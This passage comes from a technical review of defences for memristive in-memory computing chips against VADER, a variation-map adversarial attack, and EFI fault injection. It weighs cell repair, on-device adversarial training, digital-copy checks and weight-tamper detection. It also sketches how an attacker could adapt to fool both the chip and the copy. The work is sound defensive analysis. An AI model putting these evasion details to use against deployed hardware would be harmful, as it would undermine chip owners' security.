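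*Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning models* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also relies on physical differences between chips, and aims to protect users' data as well as the network. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) combines a keyed reordering with extra columns that hold a watermark, so that an owner can prove where a stolen network came from. *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard, a two-level security framework* (RRAM-Info) reports an overhead of 5% in energy and 3% in area for another design. All three designs try to keep weights or data secret, but success at that would not show that they also prevent an attacker from exploiting the chip's errors.

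A design for flash memory comes closer to hiding the errors themselves. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, include a layer whose conductances come entirely from device variation, and the chip can conceal this layer. They report that the network resists copying and attempts to reconstruct its training data. Each chip must be trained separately because no two have the same layer.

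### Repairing the deviations

Removing the deviations would leave an attacker nothing to map, but Shang and colleagues doubt that this is practical. They argue that error-correcting codes don't apply to analogue circuits, that spare cells cost too much, that repeated scanning takes too much time and power, and that nobody can fix faults inherent in the devices.

Ordinary error-correcting codes work on bits, but a crossbar adds up currents without first turning each cell's value into bits. A code therefore cannot correct errors until they are already in the sum.

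The number of spare cells a chip needs depends on how much it replaces for each fault. With 0.2% of cells stuck, as in the better of the two manufacturing processes described earlier, about 40% of 256-cell columns contain at least one stuck cell, so replacing whole columns would require many spares. For 64-cell columns, the share with a stuck cell falls to 12%.

A chip that stores each weight in two cells can often do without spares, because the controller can adjust the working cell to compensate for the stuck one. For a weight of +0.4 in a layer whose largest weight is 1, the possible results are:

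| Fault | Weight without adjustment | Best weight after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cell stuck at minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Negative cell stuck at minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Positive cell stuck at maximum | 1 | 0.4 |
| Negative cell stuck at maximum | −0.6 | 0 |

The average error falls from 0.5 to 0.2. More importantly, the remaining error is never larger than the weight, so the many weights close to zero end up almost correct. The adjustment helps with cells stuck at their maximum, the more harmful kind. The controller already detects stuck cells during programming, because they never reach their targets. But the adjustment increases the current, since both cells of a pair may now conduct strongly.

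*Row-Column Hybrid Grouping for Fault-Resilient Multi-Bit Weight Representation on IMC Arrays* spreads each multi-bit weight across both rows and columns, which gives the chip more ways to work around a stuck cell. It also tries to find a good set of values faster than existing methods do. The method is meant to improve reliability, so its effect on VADER remains to be tested.

These repairs deal with stuck cells but not the small errors in other cells, which helped the attack most in simulations by Shang and colleagues. That attack worked with about a tenth of the spread that remained on NeuRRAM after repeated reprogramming, so a manufacturer would need much better cells to remove the weakness through precision alone.

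Scanning adds less overhead than Shang and colleagues suggest, unless it has to run almost continuously. A camera that classifies one image per second uses a fully connected layer 86,400 times a day. A daily scan of a 256 by 256 crossbar, at one step per row, would add about 0.3% to that layer's work. Reading each cell ten times to average out noise would raise this to about 3%. The chip would also need a digital record of the intended weights.

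Such maintenance might help more by changing the errors than by reducing them, since rewriting every cell puts the attacker's map out of date. This would help most against an attacker who had the chip only briefly, for example during shipping. Rewriting only the cells that have drifted would leave most of the map valid. Nobody appears to have tested how often an owner would have to rewrite every cell, or how well VADER works when the map is accurate only for stuck cells.

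Temperature sensors address a different threat, an attacker who heats the chip to create more faults. Shang and colleagues object that sensors do nothing about natural errors, which is clearly true, and that they may miss heat aimed at one part of the memory. Local heating is less of a concern than this suggests, because in their own simulations the attack became less effective when faults clustered in part of an array, and heating a larger area more evenly is easier to detect. Shang and colleagues also mention baking the chip, which an attacker could do with the power off, when the sensors record nothing. A scan at the next start would reveal the new faults.

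### Training the network to withstand the attack

An owner who can't hide or remove the errors can still train the network to cope with them. This training can use knowledge of the inherent faults, although Shang and colleagues write that such knowledge can't prevent the attack.

The usual training methods were not enough. The networks that VADER fooled almost every time had both adversarial training and hardware-aware training. Lv and colleagues blame the defences for working purely in software, without information about the chip. They propose on-device adversarial training, which includes the chip's variation when it generates and learns from attacked images. With the chip's deviations $\theta$ added to the weights $W$, one way to write the goal is

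$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(W + \theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. Lv and colleagues state that this defence can resist VADER. They report neither its success rate nor the accuracy on clean images, and don't describe the attack they used in training.

The choice of $\Delta$ matters because a network trained against small changes to every pixel can still be vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels, and adding $\theta$ to the weights doesn't obviously change that. A network may resist VADER only if its training includes attacks that make large changes to a few pixels.

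The test also depends on when the attacker made the map. Training changes the weights, so adversarial images made before it may fail only because they target the older network. A fair test would let the attacker measure the chip again after training and compute new images for it. It would also include an attack that follows the deployed model's gradient, since a defence could stop attacks that use the gradient difference while leaving the chip open to ordinary white-box attacks.

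Programming errors are also hard to train against, because the last weight update introduces new ones that the training never included. Stuck cells and converter errors don't change in this way, so a sensible compromise would be to keep them fixed during training and draw the programming errors at random.

On-device training also takes a lot of computation because it must be done separately for each chip. Huang and colleagues used 50,000 forward runs to fine-tune a single chip, and adding a ten-step attack on every image would raise this to 550,000.

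Training for typical errors instead of those of one chip would avoid this drawback. In a journal article published in March 2025, Joksas and colleagues tested a small network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They simulated chips with 10% or 20% of their cells stuck at the lowest conductance and attacked them with FGSM, using limits of up to 0.2 on the change to each pixel.

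Networks trained with random stuck cells were more accurate than networks trained for perfect hardware, and remained so as the attack grew stronger. The fault rate used in training didn't have to match the chip's. Training for a 10% fault rate still helped on a chip with 20%, and on a chip with 10%, training for 20% worked even better than training for the correct rate. Joksas and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. They suggest that the random faults act like noise injection, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on particular weights.

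Part of this lead comes from the fault-trained networks' higher accuracy on clean images. The attack was also weak, because FGSM takes a single step and the attacker computed it as if the chip were perfect. These results make hardware-aware training attractive as a low-overhead first measure, but VADER still succeeded against Lv and colleagues' networks, which were also trained this way.

Cherupally and colleagues trained networks with noise measured on three RRAM chips instead of an assumed fault rate. For a residual network with 4-bit weights, this raised average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 79.39% to 90.88%, compared with 92.81% in software. Training with the combined noise of all three chips gave 91.22%, so designers might be able to use one set of weights for many chips. However, Cherupally and colleagues measured that accuracy with the combined noise rather than on each chip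 separately.

Combining the noise training with adversarial training improved adversarial accuracy by up to 25 points, compared with 6 for the noise training alone, so most of the gain probably comes from the adversarial training. The simulated errors had no fixed pattern, so the test couldn't include an attacker with a variation map.

Two other groups also aim for both adversarial defence and tolerance of device variation. The first, Bi, Xu and colleagues, published *AD2VNCS* in 2024. Joksas and colleagues cite it as an exploration of how different training adjustments can make memristor networks more robust. *Adversarial training*, a research summary from the University of Tokyo, describes a method that adds simulated weight variation to adversarial training. According to the summary, the method keeps accuracy high, and the variation itself improves robustness without additional hardware.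 The summary gives no figures and doesn't mention an attacker with a map.

### Comparing the chip with a digital copy

A chip's owner could try to detect VADER by running each image through both the chip and a digital copy of the reference model, and raising an alarm if the answers differ. The attack widens the gap between the chip's loss and the reference model's, so its images tend to make the two disagree. The attack papers don't propose this check, and nobody appears to have tested it, but the accuracies that Lv and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how it would perform.

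The check raises a false alarm when the two models disagree on a clean image, which can happen only if at least one of them is wrong. On clean MNIST images, the reference model was wrong 1.30% of the time and the simulated chip 1.17%, so the false-alarm rate would be between 0.13% and 2.47%. On CIFAR-10, the error rates were 14.89% and 8.87%, so it would be between 6% and 24%. The check looks practical for the MNIST network but not for the CIFAR-10 network, unless the owner could train the two models to agree more often.

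The share of attacks it would catch depends on the PGD images VADER starts from. If these resemble the ordinary adversarial examples that Lv and colleagues tested, and VADER's extra pixels don't change the reference model's answers, the copy would still classify about 89% of VADER's images correctly on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. The chip misclassifies nearly all of VADER's images, so nearly every image the copy gets right would raise an alarm. The assumption about the extra pixels is based on a few MNIST feature maps that Lv and colleagues show.

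An attacker who knows about the check can adapt. Instead of widening the gap, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and looks for a change that makes both models choose it:

$$\min_\delta \; J(x + \delta, t) + J'(x + \delta, t)$$

In the earlier linear example, raising the first pixel by half a unit changed both answers, so the check can't stop such an attack. But the attacker has to fool the reference model too, and a variation map doesn't help with that. The check would therefore remove much of the advantage the map gives, while leaving the network as vulnerable as its software version.

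The main drawback is the second computation on conventional hardware, which gives up much of the energy saving that justified the RRAM chip. Checking only some images would use less energy. If the owner checked one MNIST image in 20 at random, 50 attacked images would raise at least one alarm about 90% of the time. This would expose a repeated attack but probably miss an attack on a single important image. A second RRAM chip could replace the digital copy and use less energy. Its programming errors would differ from those of the first, so the attacker would have to map both chips.

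### Finding and undoing changes to the weights

A digital copy would also help against EFI, which changes the chip's answer for one chosen image but not the copy's. Lv and colleagues instead recommend that the owner keep a set of test images and periodically compare the chip's confidence scores on them with the expected scores. If they differ significantly, the owner compares the stored weights with a backup and reprograms those that have changed. The backup must be a digital copy of all the weights that the attacker cannot alter.

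They didn't test this routine, but EFI's side effects give an idea of what it could detect. On MNIST, the best version of the attack lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. If it affects a random 0.5% of images, a test set of 200 images would include at least one of them 63% of the time, and a set of 1,000 more than 99% of the time. Bai and colleagues' attack on ImageNet lowered accuracy by 0.09 points, so on the same assumption, a set of 1,000 would include an affected image 59% of the time. Checking confidence scores should be more sensitive than checking whether answers are right, because the scores can shift without changing the label.

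Natural changes make the alarm threshold harder to set. In Lammie and colleagues' simulation of phase-change memory, drift alone lowered accuracy by about 6 points in a week. On a chip that drifted this much, a threshold low enough to catch EFI might cause frequent false alarms, but a higher one would miss the attack. Comparing the weights instead of waiting for the test to fail would avoid part of this problem if EFI's changes are larger than the usual errors, but Lv and colleagues don't report how large those changes are.

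The test images must also stay secret. Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the label a network gives one image without changing the labels it gives 999 others, so an attacker who had the test images could keep their labels unchanged and pass the check. A fixed schedule would also be risky, because the attacker could restore the original weights before the next check.

The routine can't detect VADER because VADER changes nothing on the chip. Shang and colleagues make a similar objection to defences that look for injected faults by analysing test results. Natural faults occur at random and barely affect ordinary accuracy, so a chip that is vulnerable to VADER can pass every such test.
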